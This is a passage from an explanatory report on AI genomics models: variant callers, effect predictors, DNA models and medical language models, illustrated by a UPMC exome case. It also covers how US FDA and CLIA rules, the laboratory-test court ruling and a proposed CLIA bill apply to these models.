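# Bringing AI genomics models into clinical practice: explainability, regulatory approval and evidence

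## What AI genomics models do and how far they have reached the clinic

AI genomics models are computer programs that learn from large collections of DNA sequences, proteins, patient records or scientific papers, and help people find and interpret variants in a patient's DNA. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence, the agreed standard copy of the human genome. Everyone carries millions of variants, nearly all of them harmless. A few cause disease, and much of clinical genetics consists of distinguishing these from the harmless ones.

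Doctors order genetic tests to diagnose rare diseases, look for inherited cancer risk and choose treatments. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical exome sequencing*, Pan, Danley and colleagues (2026) estimate that interpreting the results takes an average of 20 to 40 hours of expert time per case, which AI developers hope to reduce. However, research is well ahead of clinical practice. In *Artificial intelligence for genomic science*, Rodrigues, Parise and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,040 studies, more than nine in ten of them from 2018 or later, and found that prospective evaluations at several sites were rare.

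### From a blood sample to a signed report

The UPMC Clinical Genomics Laboratory in Pittsburgh has run its exome tests through a commercial AI platform, Illumina's Emedgene, since 2021. An exome test reads the one to two percent of the genome that codes for proteins. Pan and colleagues reviewed the results of 822 children the laboratory tested between January 2021 and July 2024. One was a 16-year-old boy with developmental delay, seizures, migraines and attacks of one-sided paralysis. His chromosome and metabolic tests were normal, and tests of three single genes had found nothing.

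A genetic counsellor at the laboratory reviewed each child's records and entered the symptoms as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary that software can match against known diseases. AI can also be used before this step. *AI in variant analysis* (Wilk, Taluri and colleagues, 2026) mentions Face2Gene, which matches facial features to genetic syndromes, and programs that search electronic health records for patients who should have a genetic test.

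Technicians then extracted DNA from the boy's blood and sequenced his exome in short fragments, or reads, of 150 letters. Software aligned the reads to the reference genome, and a variant caller distinguished real differences from machine errors. At UPMC, the caller accepted a variant if at least ten reads covered the position and at least 20% of them showed the change. The output is a VCF (variant call format) file, the standard file for listing a sample's variants, one per row. The relevant row for this boy listed chromosome 19, position 41,970,211, reference letter A and observed letter G.

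AI callers replace hand-written statistical rules at this step. Google's DeepVariant converts the stack of reads at each position into an image-like form, and a neural network estimates the probability that the person carries zero, one or two copies of the change. Mistakes at this step are hard to correct later. In two other UPMC children, the disease-causing variant appeared in only 11% and 15% of the reads because near-copies of the gene elsewhere in the genome had disrupted the alignment. The quality filter removed both variants before the AI platform could rank them. Staff recovered them only because the children's symptoms pointed so clearly to one gene that someone switched off the filters and searched it by hand.

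Next, in a step called annotation, software adds information from databases and prediction programs to each variant's row, including the gene, the change to the protein, how common the variant is in the population, and whether another laboratory has reported it. The boy's variant is in the gene *ATP1A3* and replaces the amino acid leucine with another, proline. Geneticists call this kind of change a missense variant.

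An exome still leaves far too many annotated variants for a person to read, so Emedgene compared them with the boy's symptoms and his mother's DNA. Emedgene's current version puts the ten best matches in a "most likely" group and up to about 190 more in a "candidate" group. Two of the boy's variants were in the "most likely" group, the one in *ATP1A3* and another in *MAPK8IP3*. Both genes are linked to neurological disease that fitted his symptoms.

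The AI platform gave both variants the same tag, and an analyst who classified them by hand could not call either one harmful or harmless. A sample from the father later allowed the laboratory to tell them apart. He carried the *MAPK8IP3* variant, so the laboratory downgraded it to likely benign. Neither parent carried the *ATP1A3* variant, which meant it had arisen new in the boy, and the laboratory upgraded it to likely pathogenic.

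Platforms such as Franklin and VarSome can also apply many of the classification rules automatically. According to Wilk and colleagues, some rules are easy to automate, such as whether a variant is missing from population databases, while others depend on loosely worded judgements, such as whether it is in a mutational "hot spot". At UPMC, a counsellor and a laboratory director reviewed the analyst's selection before finalising the report, and staff confirmed most of the harmful findings with a separate sequencing method. Software can also help write the report. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in cancer care that run from the VCF file to a structured report, which people check before a hospital's tumour board discusses it.

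### The five classes, and why the middle one is so full

The UPMC analyst applied rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published in 2015 together with another US professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). This framework combines evidence to place a variant in one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Laboratories outside the US also use it, and the UK's Association for Clinical Genomic Science publishes its own notes on applying the criteria (ACGS, 2024).

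Newer practice classifies a variant by adding up points for the evidence. On teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026), a variant with 10 points or more is pathogenic, 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, 0 to 5 is uncertain, −1 to −5 is likely benign, and −6 or lower is benign. On that scale, the evidence from the father's sample moved the boy's *ATP1A3* variant past the 6-point threshold for likely pathogenic.

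A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is one for which the evidence does not show whether it causes disease. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement by Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), describes the class as covering any probability of causing disease from 10% to 90%. Where its borders lie matters to patients because, according to *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms*, a pathogenic or likely pathogenic result typically prompts medical action, while a VUS typically defers it. At UPMC, 22% of the children received a definite diagnosis and 40% received an uncertain result.

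Rarity is a major reason why so many variants are classified as variants of uncertain significance (VUS). ClinVar, the public archive to which laboratories send their classifications, holds more than four million different variants. Mighton and colleagues note that 78% of them were each submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have been found in a single person. Evidence that depends on comparing patients cannot build up when only one patient is known. Test design also contributes, because laboratories now offer panels that cover many more genes than before, and about a third of panel reports include at least one VUS. Patients from ancestry groups under-represented in databases and clinical studies receive more of them. Testing patients without their relatives also adds uncertain results. At UPMC, 55% of children tested alone had one, compared with 33% of those tested with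 both parents.

Classifying a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) mostly requires more observation of patients, families and cells, which a better algorithm does not supply. Wilk and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about AI in this field, write that reclassifying a VUS usually takes new biological evidence, which AI cannot replace. They cite DYNA, a disease-specific model that reclassified about 9% of some 17,000 uncertain heart-muscle variants. That would be useful if the new classifications held up, but the rest remained uncertain. The uncertain class also contains fewer disease-causing variants than one might expect. Figures collected by Mighton and colleagues show that when laboratories reclassify a VUS, they move it towards benign 75% to 95% of the time.

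A coming revision of the standards will split variants of uncertain significance into high, middle and low tiers, so that clinicians can focus on those nearest to likely pathogenic. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had laboratories classify 30 variants under the draft standards, with each variant classified about 26 times. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the harmful side, uncertain or on the benign side. The organisers supplied the evidence in advance, so the pilot tested the rules but not how well laboratories find evidence themselves. A further pilot was due to begin in March 2026.

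### Five kinds of system

The term "AI in genomics" covers systems that differ in their inputs, their outputs and who reads those outputs.

| Kind of system | Examples | Input | Output | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant caller | DeepVariant, Clair3 | Aligned sequencing reads | A VCF file | Laboratory bioinformatics staff |
| Variant effect predictor | REVEL, AlphaMissense, popEVE | One variant, usually missense | A score for likely damage or disease | Variant analyst |
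| DNA or regulatory model | Evo 2, AlphaGenome | A long stretch of DNA | The probability of the sequence, or predicted molecular activity | Researcher |
| Medical language model | General models such as GPT-5, or systems built for curation | Papers, patient records | Extracted evidence, summaries, suggestions | Curator, clinician, patient |
| Fixed classifier inside one test | MammaPrint | Measurements from that test | A risk category | Treating doctor |

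Commercial platforms such as Emedgene span more than one of these rows. They combine the scores of several models with the patient's symptoms and return a ranked list.

Variant effect predictors differ mainly in the information they use to predict harm. REVEL is an ensemble, which pools the scores of older predictors. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for genomic variant prediction* (Pakpahan, Sihombing and colleagues, 2026) observes that such pooling improves reliability but reduces transparency. Google DeepMind developed AlphaMissense from its protein-structure model, AlphaFold. The newer popEVE combines evolutionary evidence with human population data so that users can compare scores between genes. Illumina's PrimateAI-3D learns without any human disease labels. Kyle Farh of Illumina explained at a 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Exploring Applications of AI in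 Genomics and Precision Health* (2026), that researchers sequenced 233 primate species and reasoned that a variant common in other primates is unlikely to cause severe disease in people. The model treats regions of a protein that lack these tolerated variants as suspicious.

These predictors deal chiefly with proteins, and most of the genome does not code for protein. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a DNA language model: it trained on the DNA of a great many species by predicting the next letter of the sequence. To score a variant, a researcher computes

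log P(sequence with the variant) − log P(reference sequence).

A strongly negative result means that the altered sequence looks unlike sequences that evolution has tended to keep. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes a model that instead takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along them, such as gene activity and how accessible the DNA is to the cell's machinery. Comparing AlphaGenome's predictions with and without a variant gives an estimate of what the variant changes.

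The genome has about three billion positions, and each could change to any of three other letters. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published predictions for the effects of all nine billion possible changes (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*). According to Scientific American, the catalogue, AlphaGenome Atlas, gives each change an impact score that combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense.

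Medical language models are large language models applied to clinical text, including what people have written about variants. Mullai Murugan of Baylor College of Medicine told the National Academies workshop about a test in which five models searched 281 publications for a given variant and counted the patients whose cases met one ACMG/AMP criterion, a job that had always needed an expert reader. Fixed classifiers are the oldest and simplest of the five kinds. MammaPrint measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumour and classifies the patient as at low or high risk of the cancer returning elsewhere in the body. Its developers derived the formula from data on past patients and then fixed it, so some people would hesitate to call it AI, but this report includes it because it has gone furthest into clinical use.

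### Are these models in routine use?

Reviews of the field often answer no. İlgen and colleagues write that many language-based systems for cancer genomics do well in retrospective tests and that few reach sustained clinical deployment. Melissa Haendel of the University of North Carolina told the National Academies workshop that implementation "trails far behind the technology". Both seem right about what they had in view. As a statement about every kind of model in the table it is false, and the trouble lies in the word "use", which covers four different arrangements:

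- research only, where nothing the model produces reaches a patient's report;
- expert-weighed evidence, where a laboratory specialist considers the output along with everything else and signs the result;
- part of an authorised test, where a regulator or certifying body has assessed a product that contains the model;
- the model's own authority, where its output settles the matter and no person reviews it.

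Variant effect predictors have been in routine use for years as evidence that experts weigh. According to the 2026 review *Genetic Testing in Inherited Retinal Disease*, laboratories routinely build CADD, REVEL, SpliceAI and AlphaMissense into their pipelines. In *Clinical Impact of Germline Multigene Sequencing in Pediatric Cohorts*, a study of childhood tumours, the platform Franklin converted scores from REVEL, AlphaMissense and other predictors into ACMG/AMP evidence codes. People then reviewed each automatic classification and overrode it where clinical data conflicted with it. Neither paper's list of predictors includes popEVE.

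Emedgene is at the same level. Wilk and colleagues report that UPMC has used it to help produce patients' reports since 2021, although it is labelled "research use only". UPMC can do this because the label limits what Illumina claims for the software, and the laboratory is responsible for the test it has built around it. A maker's label is therefore a poor guide to whether patients' results already depend on a product.

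Variant callers fit the scale less neatly. Wilk and colleagues say AI callers have already reduced manual filtering, but they name no hospital that relies on one. A laboratory that adopts one checks the whole pipeline and confirms selected findings by another method. Experts assess the system and the few variants that reach the report, rather than each of the thousands of calls.

DNA and regulatory models are still used only in research. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid using the model "for clinical purposes". The company's best example so far is a research finding. Scientists at the Broad Institute applied the Atlas impact score to unsolved rare-disease cases and found a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to severe childhood epilepsy. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, a wrong instruction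 for joining pieces of the gene's message, and laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction. This is a single success that the developer chose to report. Žiga Avsec, who leads genomics at Google DeepMind, described the Atlas to Scientific American as a starting point. Wilk and colleagues list Evo 2 among annotation tools but do not name a laboratory that reports results from it.

SpliceAI, which predicts splicing errors, also reads raw DNA sequence and is on the list of routine tools, so reading raw sequence can hardly be the reason these models are not. SpliceAI has a narrower task, laboratories have had years to learn where it fails, and no such terms keep it out of their pipelines.

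Language models are used at more than one level. The Baylor test was a benchmark, which is research. Genomenon, which catalogues variants from the literature, already uses language models to index papers. About 100 genetic experts curate the results before the company supplies them for clinical diagnosis, so the models contribute indirectly to the evidence that experts weigh. Patients and parents also use language models on their own, outside any laboratory's control. Nephi Walton, a geneticist at Wake Forest University, described three people who consulted them about their own or their child's symptoms. Two asked for a particular genetic test, which confirmed what the model had suggested. The third concluded that her child needed a geneticist and eventually got to see one. In each case the chatbot influenced who reached genetic care, but a doctor still had to order the test.

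Regulators have authorised fixed classifiers such as MammaPrint, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2007. VarSome's clinical platform, a more recent European case, differs in that it classifies variants for an expert to check. It holds a Class C certificate under the EU's rules for diagnostic products, according to Wilk and colleagues.

For inherited variants, no laboratory or company mentioned so far relies on a model alone for the final decision. UPMC's staff reviewed every variant that Emedgene flagged. But a ranking program still has some influence over which variants go unreviewed, because no one has time to read those it leaves out. In UPMC's uncertain cases, 30 of the 477 reported variants had no AI tag and were reported only because the laboratory had added its own filters. Pan and colleagues also found that the platform had flagged 98.7% of the harmful variants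 reported in diagnosed children. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure covers only variants that the laboratory found, so it excludes any that both the software and the staff missed.

### Valid in what sense?

To move a model up this scale, a laboratory has to show that the model works, which geneticists take to mean three different things. The boy's *ATP1A3* variant can illustrate all three.

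Analytical validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, correctly and repeatably. Here that means whether the letter at position 41,970,211 is a G on one of the patient's two copies of chromosome 19, and whether a second run would find the same. For a prediction model, it means that the same variant, in the right version of the gene, should get the same score each time. Software updates can disrupt this, as can the variant-calling software that runs before the model. Another UPMC patient had a single four-letter change in the gene *OCA2*, which the calling software split into four separate variants. The AI platform then tagged all four, although they had not occurred separately, and an analyst merged them by hand.

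Clinical validity is whether a result corresponds to the disease it is said to indicate. Harmful variants in *ATP1A3* cause alternating hemiplegia of childhood, a disorder of recurring one-sided paralysis. The boy had such attacks, and the variant was new in him rather than inherited. Together, these facts are good evidence that the variant explains his illness. The AI platform's tag is much weaker evidence, because the *MAPK8IP3* variant had the same tag and turned out to be likely benign. A high rank means that a variant deserves a look, but nobody has shown that it is clinically valid as a diagnosis.

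A result has clinical utility if using it improves decisions or health. For this family, an answer could end years of testing and help the parents understand the risk to another child, and it might change the boy's treatment. A correct answer doesn't guarantee these benefits, and Pan and colleagues' account of the case ends with the new classification, so it doesn't show whether any of them followed.

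The utility of the AI platform is a separate question, because the laboratory might have found the variant without it. Pan and colleagues had no direct comparison with the laboratory's work before AI, and they say that changes in patients and methods over the years make any historical comparison unreliable. Their 22% diagnosis rate is within the 20% to 40% that exome testing usually achieves. The study shows that a laboratory can run such a platform for years with an ordinary diagnosis rate, but it does not show how many children, if any, were diagnosed because of the platform.

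## Finding which United States rules apply

In the United States, the rules for a genomics model depend largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patient group its maker states for it. The same program can fall under different rules if a company sells it for diagnosing children and a university offers it to researchers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much medical software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees clinical laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA).

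A product is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company that says its software "finds the variant behind a child's epilepsy" is claiming such a use, while one that says its software "ranks variants in a research cohort" is not. *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that intended use depends on how a company designs, describes and markets its software as well as on the label. A sales demonstration built around patients' reports could therefore establish a medical use despite a careful disclaimer.

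This is also how the label "research use only" works. Under FDA policy, a company may not promote a product with that label for clinical diagnosis, and the agency has acted against companies whose marketing suggested otherwise. UPMC has used Emedgene under this label for years, but Arnold & Porter warn that the FDA may examine whether laboratories are in practice using such products clinically. The agency's written guidance on the label is narrow and non-binding, and it dates from before algorithms became an essential part of complex tests. Little of it applies to a company whose program ranks patients' variants every week.

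### Which decision support escapes device regulation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some of it from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it reads the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on January 29. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

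1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on material from the body), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
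4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, without relying primarily on them.

Software must meet every criterion, so a good explanation under criterion 4 does not make up for failing another. Most clinical genomics software fails criterion 1.

The FDA reaches that result by following the data from the sequencing machine, which detects fluorescent light from tagged DNA. Software converts the light into letters and then into sequences. The agency calls these sequences a pattern, by which it means "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal, as with the waveform from a heart monitor. The term also covers VCF files, even those already filtered to disease-associated variants. Software that analyses these patterns to identify variants, or to work out their clinical relevance, fails criterion 1. On this reading, a variant caller or a platform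 that ranks a patient's variants is a device if its maker sells it for clinical use.

Criterion 2 covers the information that software may use instead. A single, clinically meaningful result, such as one blood glucose measurement, is medical information, whereas a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In genetics, the closest equivalent to the single glucose measurement is a finding in a finished report, and most of the agency's own examples fit this comparison.

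| What the software does | Genetic input | Status under the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends FDA-approved treatments | A VCF file from a sequencing machine | Device |
| Suggests more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound | *BRCA1* status in the medical record | Not a device, if it also meets criterion 4 |
| Lists approved lung cancer drugs | The result of an FDA-authorised *EGFR* test, entered by the clinician | Not a device, if it also meets criterion 4 |
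| Predicts the risk of future heart disease | Variant data without established relevance to the prediction | Device |
| Estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant | Genomic data not accepted for that use | Device |

The *BRCA1* status in the second row also began as raw sequence data, but a laboratory has interpreted the sequence before the software reads it, and a clinician can discuss the result with the patient. The conditions are stricter in the *EGFR* example, where the patient must have the same cancer for which the developers validated the test, and the software may list only drugs approved for use with that test.

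These conditions do not make clear whether results from laboratories' own tests qualify. Under the guidance, device results generally count as medical information if clinicians use them in line with FDA-required labelling. Most laboratory-developed tests have never been through FDA review and so have no such labelling. The *BRCA1* example does not require an authorised test, which suggests that the FDA would accept at least some of these results. It is unclear whether it would also accept a rare finding in a gene such as *ATP1A3*.

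Under criterion 3, the software may inform a professional's judgement but may not replace or direct it. A list of options meets this criterion, even if it is ranked, but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not. The 2026 guidance adds that if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion", which means that it will not enforce the device rules against the product. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 guidance with an almost identical version of the 2026 guidance from earlier in January. The 2022 text treated any risk score for a specific disease as failing criterion 3. The FDA has removed that passage and now lists several risk scores among the products to which it will apply this discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger, who are lawyers, do not see why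 the FDA chose this route over reading the criterion more broadly. The practical effect for developers is the same for now, but the agency can withdraw its discretion later.

The concession does little for genomics. Both risk predictors in the table would escape enforcement if they used only ordinary clinical data, but their genetic input brings them back under FDA oversight. The guidance doesn't define how much evidence gives a variant "established relevance", so a company adding genetic data to a risk score has to argue that its variants qualify.

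Criterion 3 also covers only software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their families meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA may not enforce its requirements for low-risk products. Some parents have consulted chatbots about their children's symptoms. If a company offers a general chatbot with no medical purpose, this use doesn't by itself change the chatbot's intended use, but advertising it for finding genetic diagnoses probably would.

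A company could dispute the FDA's reading by arguing that a VCF file is a list of laboratory results and therefore medical information. The word "pattern" is in the statute, but the FDA added the VCF example in guidance, which is not binding. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so a judge would not have to accept the FDA's view. Launching a product on this argument would still be risky because the guidance addresses the point so directly.

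### The laboratory route

A laboratory can also build a model into its own test and sell only the results. A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Under the FDA's traditional definition, the laboratory must also hold CLIA certification and meet the requirements for high-complexity testing. UPMC's exome test, which includes Emedgene, is a test of this kind.

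For decades the FDA said that LDTs were devices but generally chose not to enforce the device rules against them. When Congress gave the agency power over devices in 1976, most such tests were small-scale and manual, and hospital specialists ran them for their own patients. Later, national companies began to sell complex genetic tests by post from a central laboratory. The FDA tried several times to set out which tests it would regulate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025), draft guidance in 2006 and 2007 singled out tests with non-transparent results that a doctor could not derive independently. Many AI models would fit that description, but the agency never finalised the guidance.

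On May 6, 2024, the FDA published a rule to end the general exemption. It added a few words to the definition of in vitro diagnostic products to include those made by a laboratory. Laboratories would have had four years to comply in stages, beginning with error reporting and ending with FDA review before a test went on sale. The agency estimated that the rule would affect about 79,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories and cost between $13 billion and $79 billion over 20 years.

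Two laboratory associations and their co-plaintiffs sued, and on March 31, 2025, federal judge Sean Jordan in Texas struck down the rule. Papagiannopoulos explains his reasoning in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The statute defines a device with a list that includes instruments, machines, implants and reagents, and ends with "other similar or related article". Jordan read all of these as physical things. The FDA had argued that a laboratory's reagents, instruments and other components together form a "test system", which is itself a device. Jordan answered that a heart operation does not become a device because the surgeon uses instruments, and that a radiologist who reads an X-ray provides a service even though the X-ray machine is a device.

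The judge also relied on the history of the two laws. He reasoned that if the FDA had been able to regulate laboratory tests since 1976, Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA in 1988. The government replied that CLIA deals with how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law deals with whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. The difference is real, but it did not persuade him that Congress had meant both laws to apply. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally rescinded the rule in September 2025.

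The ruling does not settle whether the FDA can regulate software used in a laboratory's test. Papagiannopoulos thinks that companies could use the court's reasoning to challenge the FDA's authority over diagnostic software and clinical AI, since neither is a physical article. Arnold & Porter are more cautious, saying that software may be a device in its own right even when it is part of an LDT. The Congressional Research Service lists the question as unresolved.

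The cautious view seems right for software that a company sells. Congress removed some software from the device definition in 2016, which would have been pointless if the definition had not covered any software. The judge made much the same argument about CLIA. The argument is weaker for a program that a laboratory writes and never distributes, because the laboratory is then offering only a service.

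The word "single" may also cause problems. The court described these tests as ones that professionals develop, validate and perform "within a single clinical laboratory". As Papagiannopoulos observes, it did not explain what happens when more than one organisation develops a test, which is normal with AI. A laboratory may take a model from a university, run it on a cloud company's computers and combine it with a vendor's ranking program.

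### What a laboratory must show before using a model

A laboratory that takes this route must still comply with CLIA. It needs a certificate from CMS or accreditation from a CMS-approved body. For high-complexity tests, the director must be a physician or hold a relevant doctorate. The laboratory must also run quality controls, pass external proficiency tests several times a year and accept regular inspections.

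Before a laboratory reports patients' results from a test it developed itself, it has to establish and document how the test performs. In a letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology lists the performance characteristics as accuracy, precision, reportable range, reference interval, analytical sensitivity and analytical specificity (AMP, 2026).

These measures suit a variant caller well. A laboratory can run a sample whose sequence it already knows, count the true variants the caller finds and the false ones it adds, and repeat the run to see whether the results change. These measures are much harder to apply to a variant effect predictor. Precision is easy to show for a fixed model, but accuracy is difficult because the score predicts harm, and checking it means finding out whether high-scoring variants cause disease. This is clinical validity, which CLIA does not address, as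 Papagiannopoulos notes. For most LDTs, no other federal rule addresses it either.

Updating a model changes one step of the test, so the laboratory has to confirm that the test still performs as documented before it reports results from it. The new scores could move dozens of variants from one class to another even if the variant caller performs as well as before. A careful laboratory would rerun past cases through both versions and have an expert examine every variant whose class changes. It would also record the model version in each report, so that staff can identify the affected patients if a fault is discovered later. CLIA does not require FDA permission for any of this, which is a large part of the route's appeal.

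Accreditation bodies can ask for more. According to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which inspects and accredits laboratories, treats AI in clinical pathology as part of the laboratory's test system, and therefore as the director's responsibility. CAP expects laboratories to have controls, performance measures and corrective procedures for drift, a gradual change in a model's performance. These expectations apply even to software that the FDA has authorised, so following the manufacturer's instructions is not enough.

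New York State comes closest to filling the gap on clinical validity. Its Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program reviews certain LDTs before laboratories may use them, and Arnold & Porter report that the review covers both analytical and clinical validity. The programme also applies to laboratories elsewhere that test specimens from New York. A laboratory that already has approval should confirm with the state whether a new model version needs another review.

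Insurers also put some pressure on laboratories. MolDX, a programme that advises on Medicare coverage of molecular tests, assesses their clinical validity and utility. A laboratory can offer a test without MolDX's approval, but may struggle to get paid for it.

### Two attempts to update CLIA

The main CLIA regulations date from 1992, before laboratories sent genome data to cloud services for interpretation. On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a request for information on how to modernise them. One section covers AI that interprets results after the laboratory work is done, including results from sequencing and pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect responses to drugs. The agencies ask how laboratories check such software and whether the regulations should address AI, automation and cloud analysis more explicitly.

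The agencies also ask about "data-only facilities", which analyse results without handling the specimen, such as a company that receives VCF files from hospitals and returns interpretations. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) explains that the agencies want to know when such a company contributes enough to a final result to need its own CLIA certificate. Whether the FDA regulates the company's software is a separate matter. FDA law concerns whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, while CLIA governs the facility that does the testing, according to the consultancy Innolitics in *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026). A company might have to satisfy both.

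CMS has not been consistent on this point. In 2023 it treated the remote review of digital laboratory data as testing under the main laboratory's certificate, but in recent payment proposals it has said that digital pathology done purely on data is not a CLIA service. Laboratory groups object. AMP wants CMS to confirm that a laboratory includes any facility examining information derived from human specimens, including genomic data, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) warns that moving the analysis to facilities outside CLIA could mean basing patients' care on incomplete or unreliable information. This concern is reasonable in genomics because a fault in the early steps can leave no trace in the VCF file, as UPMC's two missing variants show, and a company that sees only the file could not detect it.

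Comments closed on September 14, 2026. The request imposes no new duties and does not commit the agencies to issuing a rule. The pathologist Sundling (2026) reports in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* that the American Society for Clinical Pathology expects a proposal to loosen the regulations. For now, laboratories must still follow the 1992 framework.

On May 19, 2026, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced a more ambitious plan in Congress, the Enhancing CLIA Act, which would write the Texas ruling into law and tighten CLIA. Two years after enactment, every LDT in clinical use would need "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". According to the law firm Covington's summary of the bill, *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026), laboratories would not need approval before offering a test,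 but they would have to enter it in a central database and report errors that cause serious harm, within five days if a patient dies. CMS could order a laboratory to stop using a test that fell short. A laboratory could also seek an optional review from the FDA or an approved third party, which would protect the test from such challenges for the uses reviewed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026) would settle several of the questions about AI. The bill would count sequencing data and later analyses of them as "digital laboratory data", and a facility that analyses such data for identifiable patients would be a laboratory. A test would remain an LDT even if its software ran elsewhere or used material developed by others, as long as the developing laboratory took responsibility. The exemption would not cover a testing protocol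 that a company sells to unrelated laboratories.

The clinical standard may be less demanding than it sounds. A laboratory could support it with one or more kinds of documented evidence from a list that includes clinical studies, case histories and published papers, so it might cite the paper that introduced a model. The standard's effect would depend on whether CMS questioned such evidence.

The bill has poor prospects. The House referred it to two committees. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), it began with no cosponsors and no companion bill in the Senate, and Dunn is retiring at the end of the year. In August, *Jonathan Genzen, ARUP CMO, Explores Lab-Developed Test Oversight* (ARUP Laboratories, 2026) still described it as proposed legislation. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

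### Should the FDA review laboratories' models?

Supporters of FDA review argue first from clinical validity. A laboratory can follow every procedure correctly and still report a meaningless result if the test doesn't correspond to the disease. The government told the Texas court that the skill of the staff makes no difference when this happens. Some evidence also shows that relying on laboratories can go wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA let laboratories use their own tests before it had authorised them, and it later found that some performed badly or had poor validation. Those tests were developed for a virus in an emergency, so they are only a rough guide to how a genetics laboratory with months to prepare would perform.

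Another argument for FDA review is specific to AI, because a laboratory that downloads a model may know little about the patients in its training data. CAP, whose members run laboratories, notes that models can fail when their training data are unbalanced or differ from the setting where the models are used, and says that FDA review helps ensure safeguards against this. A small laboratory could easily miss such a problem if its validation set contained few patients from the affected group. Test kit makers have a more self-interested complaint, that they must pay for FDA review while laboratories offering similar tests do not.

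Opponents reply that laboratories are already regulated under CLIA, and that a second system would delay or remove tests that patients need. ADLM stresses that laboratories often develop tests because no suitable commercial one exists, including for rare diseases. This objection is particularly strong in genomics, where thousands of disorders each affect very few people and few companies would pay for a full FDA submission for each. The FDA conceded that its rule might raise prices and reduce what laboratories could spend on new tests. Delay can also harm patients if it keeps a laboratory using an older, less accurate predictor.

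AMP adds that laboratories have an excellent record in proficiency testing. The studies it cites compare how well laboratories detect mutations, mostly in cancer genes, and they support leaving oversight of that task to CLIA. They have little bearing on AI predictors, because finding the same mutation as another laboratory does not show that a model has predicted the mutation's effect correctly.

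The two sides agree on more than the lawsuit suggests. AMP was a plaintiff, yet it wants CMS to require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every test they develop. They still disagree about who should check the evidence and whether that should happen before patients receive results. The answer might reasonably depend on how much the result relies on the model. When a laboratory director weighs a score alongside family data and published cases, as at UPMC, the burden of an FDA review of every test would probably outweigh the benefit. If a model's output were reported without human review, it would be much harder to defend leaving the check to the laboratory that profits from the test.

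### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose that a university team trains a model to score missense variants, and that it gives the boy's *ATP1A3* variant a high score.

The team first posts the model online, free, for research. The team makes no medical claim, so the model is not a device, and it reports no patients' results, so CLIA doesn't apply either. The model's device status would change if the team's website advertised it for diagnosis. It is unclear how the FDA's research-use policy applies to free software, because the agency wrote it with physical products such as reagents in mind. The Dunn bill would help by stating that articles intended solely for research are not devices. A licence can also forbid clinical use, as AlphaGenome's does, and a laboratory is contractually bound by that restriction regardless of the FDA's view.

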